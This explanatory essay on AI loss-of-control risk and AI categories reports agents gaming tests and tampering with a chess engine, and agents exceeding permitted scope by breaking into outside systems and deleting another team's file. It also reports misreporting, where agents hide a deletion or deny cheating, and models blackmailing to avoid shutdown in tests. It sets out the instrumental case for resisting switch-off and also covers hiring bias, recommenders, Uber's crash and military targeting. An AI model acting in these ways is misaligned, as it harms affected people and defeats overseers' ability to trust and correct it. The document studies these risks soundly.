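The fear that people could lose control of AI is mainly about what a system works towards, which is separate from how many tasks it can do. Deep Blue worked towards checkmate but could only play chess. An engineer could instead build a system that answers questions on every subject but does nothing between questions. If a user closed the window halfway through an answer, that system would not try to deliver the rest, whereas a goal-directed system would look for another way to finish.

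Some researchers want to build broad systems that have no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part generates theories that would explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. The system would describe the world without trying to change it. It could also act as a guardrail for agents. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder. If the Scientist AI estimates a 2% chance of serious damage and the operator's limit is 0.1%, the software blocks the deletion.

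A system that only answers questions is easy to turn into an agent. A short program can prompt it for the next step towards selling a house, carry out that step, include the result in the next prompt and repeat. The combined system works towards a sale, although the model still only answers questions. A regulator who wants to know whether a product pursues goals therefore has to examine the program and the model together.

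### Three meanings of "its own ends"

People who say an AI system has ends of its own may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is very different.

| Meaning | How to test for it | Seen so far? |
|---|---|---|
| **Unintended means:** the system pursues the goal people gave it in a way they did not want | Withdraw the task or offer an easy, legitimate way to do it, and see whether the unwanted behaviour stops | Yes, often |
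| **Unintended goal:** training gives the system a goal nobody meant it to have | Create situations in which the intended goal and the suspected one call for different actions, and see which one the system follows | Yes, in experiments |
| **New goal:** the system adopts a goal that came from neither its instructions nor its training | Show that it keeps pursuing the goal after the task ends, and that nothing in its instructions, training data or scoring explains this | No confirmed case |

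A program can learn a goal that its designers did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a coin that always lay at the far right of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the far right anyway. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level had earned the same score throughout training, so the score could not have favoured one goal over the other.

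The test for a new goal is very hard to pass, because a sceptic can always say that some passage among trillions of tokens of training text suggested the goal. The OECD also holds that every AI objective traces back to a human. People might fail by that standard too, since their goals come from genes and upbringing. Whether a system passes matters little, because one that does damage in pursuit of a goal it picked up by accident is as dangerous as one that chose the same goal freely.

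### Cheating on the task

In a well-known chess example, language models used unintended means to pursue a goal they had been given. Palisade Research told the models to win against Stockfish, a chess program they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the game's software in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. The older o1-preview tried to interfere in 36% of 123 runs.

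Engineers call this *reward hacking*, which means satisfying a check or a score without doing the job it is meant to measure. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents do this. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, and the testers ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

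| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so capable agents don't inevitably cheat at a high rate. The percentages describe scenarios that Gray Swan's researchers wrote, so they don't translate directly into everyday rates. A low score is less reassuring if a model can tell it is being tested, as many now can.

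Gray Swan lists this benchmark under "loss of control", one of its categories of catastrophic risk. The storage example looks much more like carelessness than planning. Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, makes the case for the label in its title: the same habit could do far more harm where the stakes are higher. That is plausible, but the benchmark measures only the habit and gives no evidence of a goal beyond the task.

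Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and had no earlier submissions from teammates to see, 33% cheated in the first round. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". An agent trying to get its work accepted has little reason to copy something that has just failed, so some of this behaviour may be imitation rather than the pursuit of a goal.

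### Unintended actions outside the test

Some of these actions have affected people who had nothing to do with the tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw on an outside server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassing the limits of a web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

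Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), it landed on a page about an unsolved killing and wrote in a Philadelphia police form that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The police system marked the tip as spam.

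Anthropic attributes most of the cases in the report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. This is a clear example of unintended means. The police tip is a less clear example, because Anthropic thinks the model was only producing sample content, not trying to mislead anyone. The report describes selected incidents and gives no rate, so readers can't use it to estimate how often Claude behaves this way.

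An earlier investigation, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four cases in which Claude broke into outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection live. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It also reports that the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, except that in some cases they tried to end the task. The false instructions only partly excuse the models' behaviour, because Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real.

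In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the same model took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and that the usual safeguards were off. Other companies' models behave similarly. In July, OpenAI agents left a controlled test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a security test, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models the institute checked for cheating on security tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

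Most of these cases come from security exercises, where the system is assigned to attack computers. For ordinary use, the largest collection is Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, which gathers 3,607 complaints from public posts. Software sorted them into overlapping categories, including 622 destructive actions and 217 cases of reward hacking. It rated 121 reports, or 3.4%, as severe and about 79% as negligible or minor. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that worked, so we can't use the collection to estimate a failure rate either. The complaints are still evidence that the problem occurs outside laboratories.

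### Goals that training leaves behind

Evidence of unintended goals comes mainly from experiments. In 2025 Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where emails suggested that someone was about to shut it down. The Jerusalem Post reports that the model resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96% of the tests, most often when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. Models from other developers behaved similarly, although nobody had assigned any of the models the goal of staying in service.

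The cause may be less alarming than the behaviour. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive. On this account, the model was continuing a familiar kind of story. The company also says its newer models no longer attempt blackmail. Whether the model had a survival goal or was repeating a plot may not matter to the victim, but it matters for predicting when the behaviour will recur. Behaviour driven by a goal should appear in many unfamiliar situations, while behaviour learned from stories should appear mainly in situations that resemble them.

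In a different experiment, bad behaviour did spread to unfamiliar situations. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes a model that learned to cheat in real programming environments used in developing Claude. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reports that the model then began to hide its intentions, co-operate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. This is the best evidence for the view that low-stakes cheating leads to worse behaviour. But training had rewarded this model's cheating, so it doesn't follow that a finished model with a high Gray Swan score has a hidden goal.

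No one has produced a convincing case of an AI system forming a new goal. After the first three break-ins came to light, Anthropic looked for signs that Claude had tried to escape or pursued an independent objective. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that Anthropic found none, though one older model kept attacking after recognising that it had reached live systems.

### The argument for losing control

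The argument that such systems could escape human control has four premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. Very capable AI systems will be goal-directed.
2. Their goals may differ from what people want.
3. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid being stopped.
4. People may be unable to correct the result.

It requires systems good enough at planning, persuasion or computer security to defeat the people trying to stop them. It does not require AGI under any particular definition, or a machine that chooses new goals.

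**Will capable systems be goal-directed?** The main reason to expect this is commercial. A business will pay more for software that books a trip than for software that describes how to book it, and developers train agents by rewarding finished tasks. Milton Mueller, an American scholar of internet governance, objects in *The Myth of AGI* (2024) that people who fear AI attribute human goals, desires and survival instincts to machines. His research group, the Internet Governance Project (2024), lists this as one of three connected fallacies. Another is the belief that a machine could have a general intelligence like a person's.

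In this argument, a system is goal-directed if it keeps finding new ways to reach an outcome when something blocks it, and Anthropic's persistence cases fit that description. Mueller is right that machines lack the survival instinct that evolution gave animals, but a system can be goal-directed in this sense without having desires. The objection is stronger against the claim that a system's goals last. An agent that gets round a paywall to finish a statistics project may well stop when the project is done, and the later premises are much less worrying if it does. Bengio and colleagues also reject the idea that capable systems have to be agents, which is why they propose an alternative.

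**Could their goals differ from what people want?** The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a system will not acquire good goals just by becoming more intelligent. The coin experiment shows how a system can learn an unwanted goal. Trainers can score only behaviour, and several goals may produce the same behaviour until circumstances change.

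In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a badly misdirected system would get far. Their example is the familiar story of a machine that takes an order to make paperclips so literally that it consumes the planet. They argue that a system with so little common sense would fail at small jobs first, and that the market would filter it out because no sensible organisation would put it in charge of anything important.

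This is a good reply to the paperclip story, but the filter lets a lot through. A model that cheated in 62.8% of Gray Swan's runs still reached the market. A system could also pass every small test because it understands what people want and does it while they are checking. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem to tackle during development and use. They may be right, but then the engineering has to work, and tests are least reliable for models that recognise when they are being tested.

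**Why would most goals lead to resistance?** Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, set out this idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it under the name *instrumental convergence*. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is:

> 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

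If the agent can prevent the switch-off, its chance of completing the task rises from 72% to 90%. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing a disease or sorting invoices, and similar reasoning applies to acquiring money, computing power and access. An agent whose only goal is its task therefore has a reason to acquire all three, even if it places no value on power itself.

Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot that would resist being turned off unless its designers took care. Deep Blue, by contrast, searched for winning moves but could not consider protecting its power supply, because its program represented only a chessboard. The premise applies only to systems that can consider options such as resisting shutdown, plan far enough ahead to benefit from them, and rate them as worth the effort. Designers can also define success so that ignoring a stop command counts as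 failure, in which case preventing the switch-off no longer raises the agent's chance of success.

That remedy is reasonable, but it relies on training to put the right goal into the system, and if the second premise is right, training may not do that reliably. And agents that work with real computers already deal with accounts, permissions and servers. When Claude obtained data without paying the fee, it acquired a resource because its task required one, though on a very small scale. The models in the blackmail tests seemed to resist being stopped, but if they were imitating stories, the tests are weak evidence for Omohundro's reasoning.

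**Could people correct it?** The critics' arguments are strongest on this question. The third fallacy Mueller identifies is assuming that a machine that calculates better than people would have unlimited power over physical resources and social institutions. To run a factory, an AI system would still need a building, electricity, suppliers and people who accept its orders. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, and point to audits, monitoring, narrow permissions and automatic cut-offs as ordinary protections that don't depend on the machine having good goals.

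The record so far mostly supports them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. According to the same source, surviving a determined effort to shut them down is well beyond the abilities observed in these agents.

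Routine monitoring helps only if someone does it in time. The false police tip dates from 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026 and went unnoticed until August. The delay in finding the tip did little harm because the tip went to a spam folder. A similar delay would matter more if a system could copy itself or make money in the meantime. People who fear loss of control add that a system might never need to seize power, because companies and armies could gradually give it power for the sake of speed, until switching it off became too expensive.

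Nobody can assign a reliable probability to each premise, but rough figures help to show where people disagree. Suppose a legislator gives the four premises probabilities of 90%, 50%, 60% and 10%, each on the assumption that the previous ones are true. The probability that all four are true is then 2.7%. If Mueller persuades the legislator to lower the last figure to 0.1%, the result falls to 0.027%. Anthropic describes the risk from its models' own actions as low but not negligible, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise, which is also the hardest to settle with today's evidence because the argument concerns systems more capable than any that researchers have tested.

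### Why compensation comes too late

For most harms, the law lets people act and makes them pay for any damage afterwards. This compensates victims and gives companies a reason to be careful. It works tolerably well for a deleted file or a false accusation, and the Robodebt settlements show that it can work for hundreds of thousands of people, though slowly.

Compensation works badly for loss of control, where money might not repair the harm and a court might not be able to enforce a judgment. It also deters too little, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion plans a project with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can expect to lose at most 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. A company that cared only about its own losses would therefore spend at most $5 billion on prevention, which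 is 0.5% of the expected damage.

Some scholars would reform liability rather than abandon it. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct could easily have caused a catastrophe, so that companies pay for the risk while they can still afford to. Compulsory insurance would have a similar effect, if any insurer agreed to cover the loss. Both ideas rely on warning incidents coming first. There have been many in the past year, but most did so little damage that nobody would have had much reason to sue.

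### What prevention would cost

People who take the argument seriously therefore propose controls that apply before any harm occurs. Each has drawbacks, which society would bear needlessly if the danger turned out to be small.

| Control | How it would work | Cost if the danger is overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A regulator has to examine a model before the public can use it | Useful products arrive late, and small firms struggle to afford the process |
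| Capability triggers | Extra duties begin when tests find a named ability, such as running independently on outside servers | Companies pay for tests, and false alarms hold up harmless models |
| Limits on autonomy | Agents need a person's consent for certain actions, or have no access to certain systems | Work becomes slower and more expensive |
| Ban or pause | Nobody may build systems above a set level, permanently or until certain conditions are met | Medical, scientific and economic gains are lost or delayed |
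| International agreement | Governments accept the same limits and check on each other | Inspections expose trade secrets, and the rules are hard to repeal |

If regulators required approval only for release, as they do with medicines, a system able to escape control could do so before anyone applied. Anthropic's October cases happened in tests and inside the company, and the UK incident happened in a government evaluation. The check would therefore have to cover internal use as well. Review also delays useful systems. If a new diagnostic system would save 1,000 lives a year, a six-month review would mean about 500 lives not saved, a delay that is well worth accepting to stop a catastrophe but hard to defend otherwise.

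Capability triggers probably waste the least if the critics are right, because companies pay for little beyond testing if no model ever shows the named ability. Their weak point is the test, which may miss an ability that a model has. Developers also have little incentive to look hard when a positive result would bring expensive duties.

Limits on autonomy are the most practical of these measures today, and developers have begun to adopt them voluntarily. After the October findings, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The UK institute also no longer allows internet access by default in its security tests. Testing without internet access is less realistic, however.

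Limits on agents that do everyday work are more burdensome. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, checking takes more than 13 hours a day. In practice the person will start to click "approve" without reading. It makes more sense to require consent only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, suggest deciding when to increase oversight by measuring a system on three continuous scales: how much authority it has to decide, how independently it works, and how clearly somebody is responsible for the outcome. Crossing a threshold on any scale would trigger a review. In their example, an emergency dispatch system begins by advising human dispatchers and gradually comes to act in real time, while responsibility spreads among dispatchers, developers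 and city managers. A legal category fixed at the start would not reflect that change. Engin and Hand acknowledge that moving the thresholds too often would leave companies unsure what the rules are.

Bans and pauses offer the most protection if the danger is real and near, but they also have the largest downsides if it isn't. A pause also needs a condition for ending it. A pause that lasts "until the systems are safe" may never end, since no test can prove the absence of a hidden goal, while a fixed pause of six months may end before anyone has learned much. A pause in one country would move some of the work elsewhere, perhaps to less careful developers.

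This is the main case for an international agreement, but it is also where agreement would be hardest to reach, because governments would have to trust inspections of a technology that they value for military reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restrictions that keep powerful AI in a few hands create single points of failure and leave everyone else less practised at defending themselves. They would rather work on resilience, such as better computer security and stronger institutions, which is useful even if no machine ever resists being switched off. People who accept the fourth premise reply that resilience helps only if a society can recover from its first serious failure.

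## Systems that fit several categories

The same language model can be used as a scoring tool, a text generator and an agent. Suppose a hotel chain licenses one model and uses it to rank applicants for a receptionist's job, write an advertisement for the next vacancy, and book trips for its managers with a company card. The model's weights are the same in all three tasks, but the instructions, the connected tools and what people do with the output differ.

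*No AI Without PI!* (van der Aalst, 2025) describes a common business scheme that would give each job its own label. The scheme adds a third class to predictive and generative AI, "prescriptive AI", which recommends or takes actions to reach a set goal. Van der Aalst adds that the boundaries between the classes are not crisp, and the hotel's model fits all three.

| Job | Usual label | What can go wrong | Controls that fit |
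|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants | Predictive | The scores favour some groups, and applicants never find out | Notice, appeal to a person, comparing results across groups |
| Writing an advertisement | Generative | The text promises free meals that don't exist, or copies a rival's slogan | An employee reads it before publication; advertising and copyright law |
| Booking travel | Agent | The model buys the wrong ticket or obeys instructions hidden in a web page | Spending limits, consent for non-refundable purchases, a record of every action |

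### Ranking applicants

To rank applicants, the chain's software can show the model each CV and ask for a score from 1 to 10. Suppose that for one CV the model gives "7" a probability of 50%, "8" a probability of 30% and "6" a probability of 20%. If the software draws a token at random using these probabilities, the same CV may score 7 on one run and 8 on the next. The software could instead take the weighted average, 7.1, without generating any text.

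Either way, the hotel is using a generative model to score people. The 7.1 doesn't estimate any defined outcome, because nobody trained the model on how past receptionists performed. The hotel therefore can't check the score in the way that a lender using an ordinary predictive model can check a default probability against later repayments.

Researchers can still test such scores for bias by changing the names on CVs. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan did this in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), using three open language models adapted to measure how closely two texts match. They put names associated with Black or white men or women on more than 500 real CVs, then used the models to compare them with 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and female-associated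 names in 11.1%.

The bias does not always run in that direction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave chatbots realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective. The chatbots then favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. An employer therefore can't rely on a general finding about language models and has to test its own combination of model, instructions and vacancy. Swapping the names on CVs is an easy test, but it won't reveal a bias triggered by something else on the CV, such as a career break.

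The best-known American lawsuit over automated hiring, *Mobley v. Workday*, may not concern large language models at all. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) lists the three features in dispute:

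- Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting.
- Spotlight measures how well an application matches a vacancy.
- Fetch finds past applicants whom a recruiter might want to consider.

Workday told the court that two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each employer chooses whether to switch them on. Workday was describing matching and ranking software. Its description doesn't establish whether the software includes a language model, so the case doesn't support claims about chatbots.

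No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. In June 2026 a federal judge let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports. More than 15,000 people have joined a group claim of age discrimination. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up that group and not to allow wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of applicants. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

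Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI features scored most people in the age group. It also says applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The second point is weak because most applicants for most jobs get rejection or silence anyway. A useful comparison would need rejection rates by age, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.

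The central dispute is over who made the decisions. Workday says it is a vendor and made none of them, while the plaintiffs want to hold it responsible for screening on employers' behalf. Neither argument depends on whether the software is predictive or generative.

### Writing the advertisement and booking the trip

Writing the advertisement is the easiest of the three jobs to control, because an employee can read the text before the company publishes it. But the text does not show who will see it. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job advertisements on Facebook and aimed them at the same broad audience. Facebook's delivery system, which predicts who will respond, showed advertisements for supermarket cashiers to an 85% female audience and advertisements for lumber jobs to a 90% male audience. An official who classed the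 hotel's advertisement as generative AI and checked only the text would miss the predictive system that delivers it.

For the booking job, the hotel connects the model to travel websites and a payment card, so mistakes now cost money before anyone reads the output. A limit on each payment helps, but an agent that can't buy a €900 ticket under a €500 limit might buy the two legs separately for €450 each. People gave the agent its goal, but they didn't intend it to reach the goal this way. The hotel therefore also needs a limit on the whole trip, preferably one that the bank enforces, so that the limit holds even if the model doesn't follow instructions.

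A booking agent needs different safeguards from applicant-ranking software, such as a payment limit, because comparing error rates between men and women would do little to prevent a wasted fare. Yet the hotel could turn its ranking software into a booking agent by changing a few lines of code, without going back to the company that trained the model.

### AlphaZero: learned, superhuman and narrow

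AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, has most of the properties that people associate with dangerous AI, but it can only play board games. It learned by itself, plays far better than any person and pursues a goal, changing its plan when the opponent blocks it.

David Silver and colleagues described AlphaZero in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). They gave the program the rules of each game but no examples of human games. For any position, its neural network estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. A search then uses these estimates to look several moves ahead and choose a move. After the program plays a game against itself, training adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the search's choices and the actual result. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games,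 lost six and drew the rest.

AlphaZero is also a predictive system because it estimates the chance of winning. A law that imposed strict duties on every learned, goal-directed, superhuman system would cover it, even though the worst likely outcome is a lost game. Ordinary consumer law seems sufficient for a chess program.

A system called superhuman can also have hidden weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, an open Go program built on similar methods. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, mostly by leading KataGo into a position that it misjudged. Amateurs could easily beat the attacking program. Such a flaw has little consequence in Go, but it would matter in a system that managed a power grid, and the system's average score in normal operation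 would not reveal it.

### Recommenders that shape what they predict

A social media recommender predicts what a user will do with each post, and people then decide how much each reaction should count. In 2023 Twitter published some of its weights. A predicted like counted for 0.5 and a predicted reply for 13.5. Take two invented posts and ignore all other reactions:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
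|---|---|---|---|
| A pleasant photograph | 10% | 1% | 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185 |
| A provocative opinion | 4% | 3% | 0.02 + 0.405 = 0.425 |

The opinion ranks higher even though fewer people are likely to enjoy it. The model learned the probabilities in training, but someone at Twitter chose the weights that put the opinion first. Testing the accuracy of the predictions would not reveal this choice.

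A recommender also changes the behaviour it predicts. Suppose it estimates that a user will click on 30% of cycling videos and 28% of cooking videos, so it shows only cycling. A month later the user has become more interested in cycling and clicks on 40%. The forecast that the user prefers cycling now looks more accurate, partly because the recommender made it true. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this *performative prediction* in a 2020 paper of that title.

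It is less clear how far recommenders change people's opinions. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced users' usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election. Users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not change measurably. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect in a more targeted experiment, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Over ten days on X (formerly Twitter), they showed some users more posts hostile to the other party and others fewer. Users' feelings towards that party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

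Appeals would help little here, because no single post decides anything important about the user. More suitable controls include publishing the weights, offering a feed that doesn't use personal data, and requiring randomised experiments like the one these researchers ran. A regulator who treated the system only as a predictive model would check whether its forecasts were right, but the larger concern may be how it helps make them come true.

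### Self-driving cars: learned parts and written parts

Many self-driving cars combine learned models with hand-written rules. One model identifies objects from cameras and other sensors, another predicts where those objects will move, and a planner chooses a path. The rules cover matters such as speed limits and when to brake. Some developers now train a single network to do most of this, but the combined design still shows how parts can fail together.

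In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it detected the danger, a rule meant to prevent false alarms delayed braking by one second. The employee behind the wheel was looking at a phone.

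The learned classifier made mistakes and changed its classification of Herzberg, but people had written the rules that discarded her earlier positions and delayed the brakes. Someone who only tested the classifier's accuracy or only read the written rules would have missed part of the problem. Regulators need to test the whole car in difficult situations and keep detailed records from the road. They should also test the human supervisor, who was the last safeguard in Tempe.

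### Maven in the war on Iran

The American military uses software called the Maven Smart System to find and select targets. The system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the total passed 13,000 within 38 days.

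Maven combines several kinds of software. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The military needs this because it collects far more images than people can review. A commercial satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures. A separate algorithm ranks the weapons available for a strike. Users can compare the weapons by distance, fuel and time, then order the strike from the same screen. Anthropic's Claude, a language model, was added later and appears to let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

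Reports differ on what Claude did in the war. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that it was an add-on that helped other parts of Maven work together and did not directly recommend targets. The Decoder cites a Washington Post report that "the system" suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Both accounts could be true, because Maven generated targets before it had any language model. CSIS describes demonstrations by Maven's main contractor, Palantir, in which an AI assistant proposes courses of action, but these don't show how officers used the product against Iran. The government stated in a lawsuit that it had also used Grok, a rival language model, for strikes on Iran, according to Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*.

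A strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Defense One had earlier given a toll of 175. American officials have confirmed US involvement to several news organisations, whose reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

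The most specific explanation comes from a preliminary investigation, which Defense One describes, citing a New York Times report. The school building had once belonged to the Iranian military base next door, but it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change and kept the school listed as a military site. If so, the error began with an outdated record. An image model can correctly recognise a building without identifying who uses it, and a chatbot that accurately summarised the record would have repeated the mistake.

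AI may still have made it harder to catch the error in time. Defense One concludes that Maven let the military select targets faster than people could verify them, while CSIS argues that the system can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. CSIS reports that in exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. But a smaller team also has fewer people who might have noticed a playground. The figure of 1,000 targets a day doesn't show whether people had too little time to verify targets, because planners prepare target lists before a war and may have had months to check them.

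The operation's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators get very little time to review each target. Both statements can be true, because an officer can approve every strike and still have no real chance to find a mistake in the file.

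Maven also raised these questions before it included a chatbot, when rules that covered only generative AI would not have applied to it. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, its detection software flagged a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Barakat, a man on his way home with two friends, lost an arm and that both friends died. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

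Suitable controls for Maven would start with the data. The military could show the age of every target record and require old ones to be rechecked against recent images and lists of protected buildings. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results after a strike. He said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them.

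Anthropic also tried to control Claude's use by contract. According to CSIS, it refused a Pentagon demand to drop terms that restricted Claude's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. But that restriction would not have covered Maven's use in Iran if officers approved each target, as Cooper says they did, however little time they had to do it.

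### Which boundaries hold

The distinction between written rules and learning is still useful in these cases if people apply it to each component rather than to the whole system. Investigators in Tempe could trace the braking delay to a rule that Uber's engineers wrote and the changing classifications to a trained model, and the two faults need different repairs.

The distinction between one task and many also holds fairly well, although it is a matter of degree. Changing AlphaZero's instructions cannot make it write a job advertisement, but the hotel's model can write one even when it is being used to rank applicants. Restricting a product to one task therefore does not remove the model's other abilities.

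Prediction and generation are much harder to separate once people use a system. The hotel gets its applicant scores from a model built to write text, and Maven's analysts can question a language model about a detector's output. The employer's reliance on the score matters to an applicant, whichever method produced it.

Whether a system is a tool or an agent depends on its permissions and on how closely people supervise it. The hotel's model becomes an agent when it can use the company card, while Maven is still formally a tool because an officer approves each strike. If the officer approves nearly every suggestion within seconds, there may be little practical difference between Maven and an agent. This is one reason some scholars would replace such categories with continuous scales. To judge how much control people have, an inspector would need to know how long reviewers spend on each suggestion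 and how often they reject one.

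## How existing laws draw the lines

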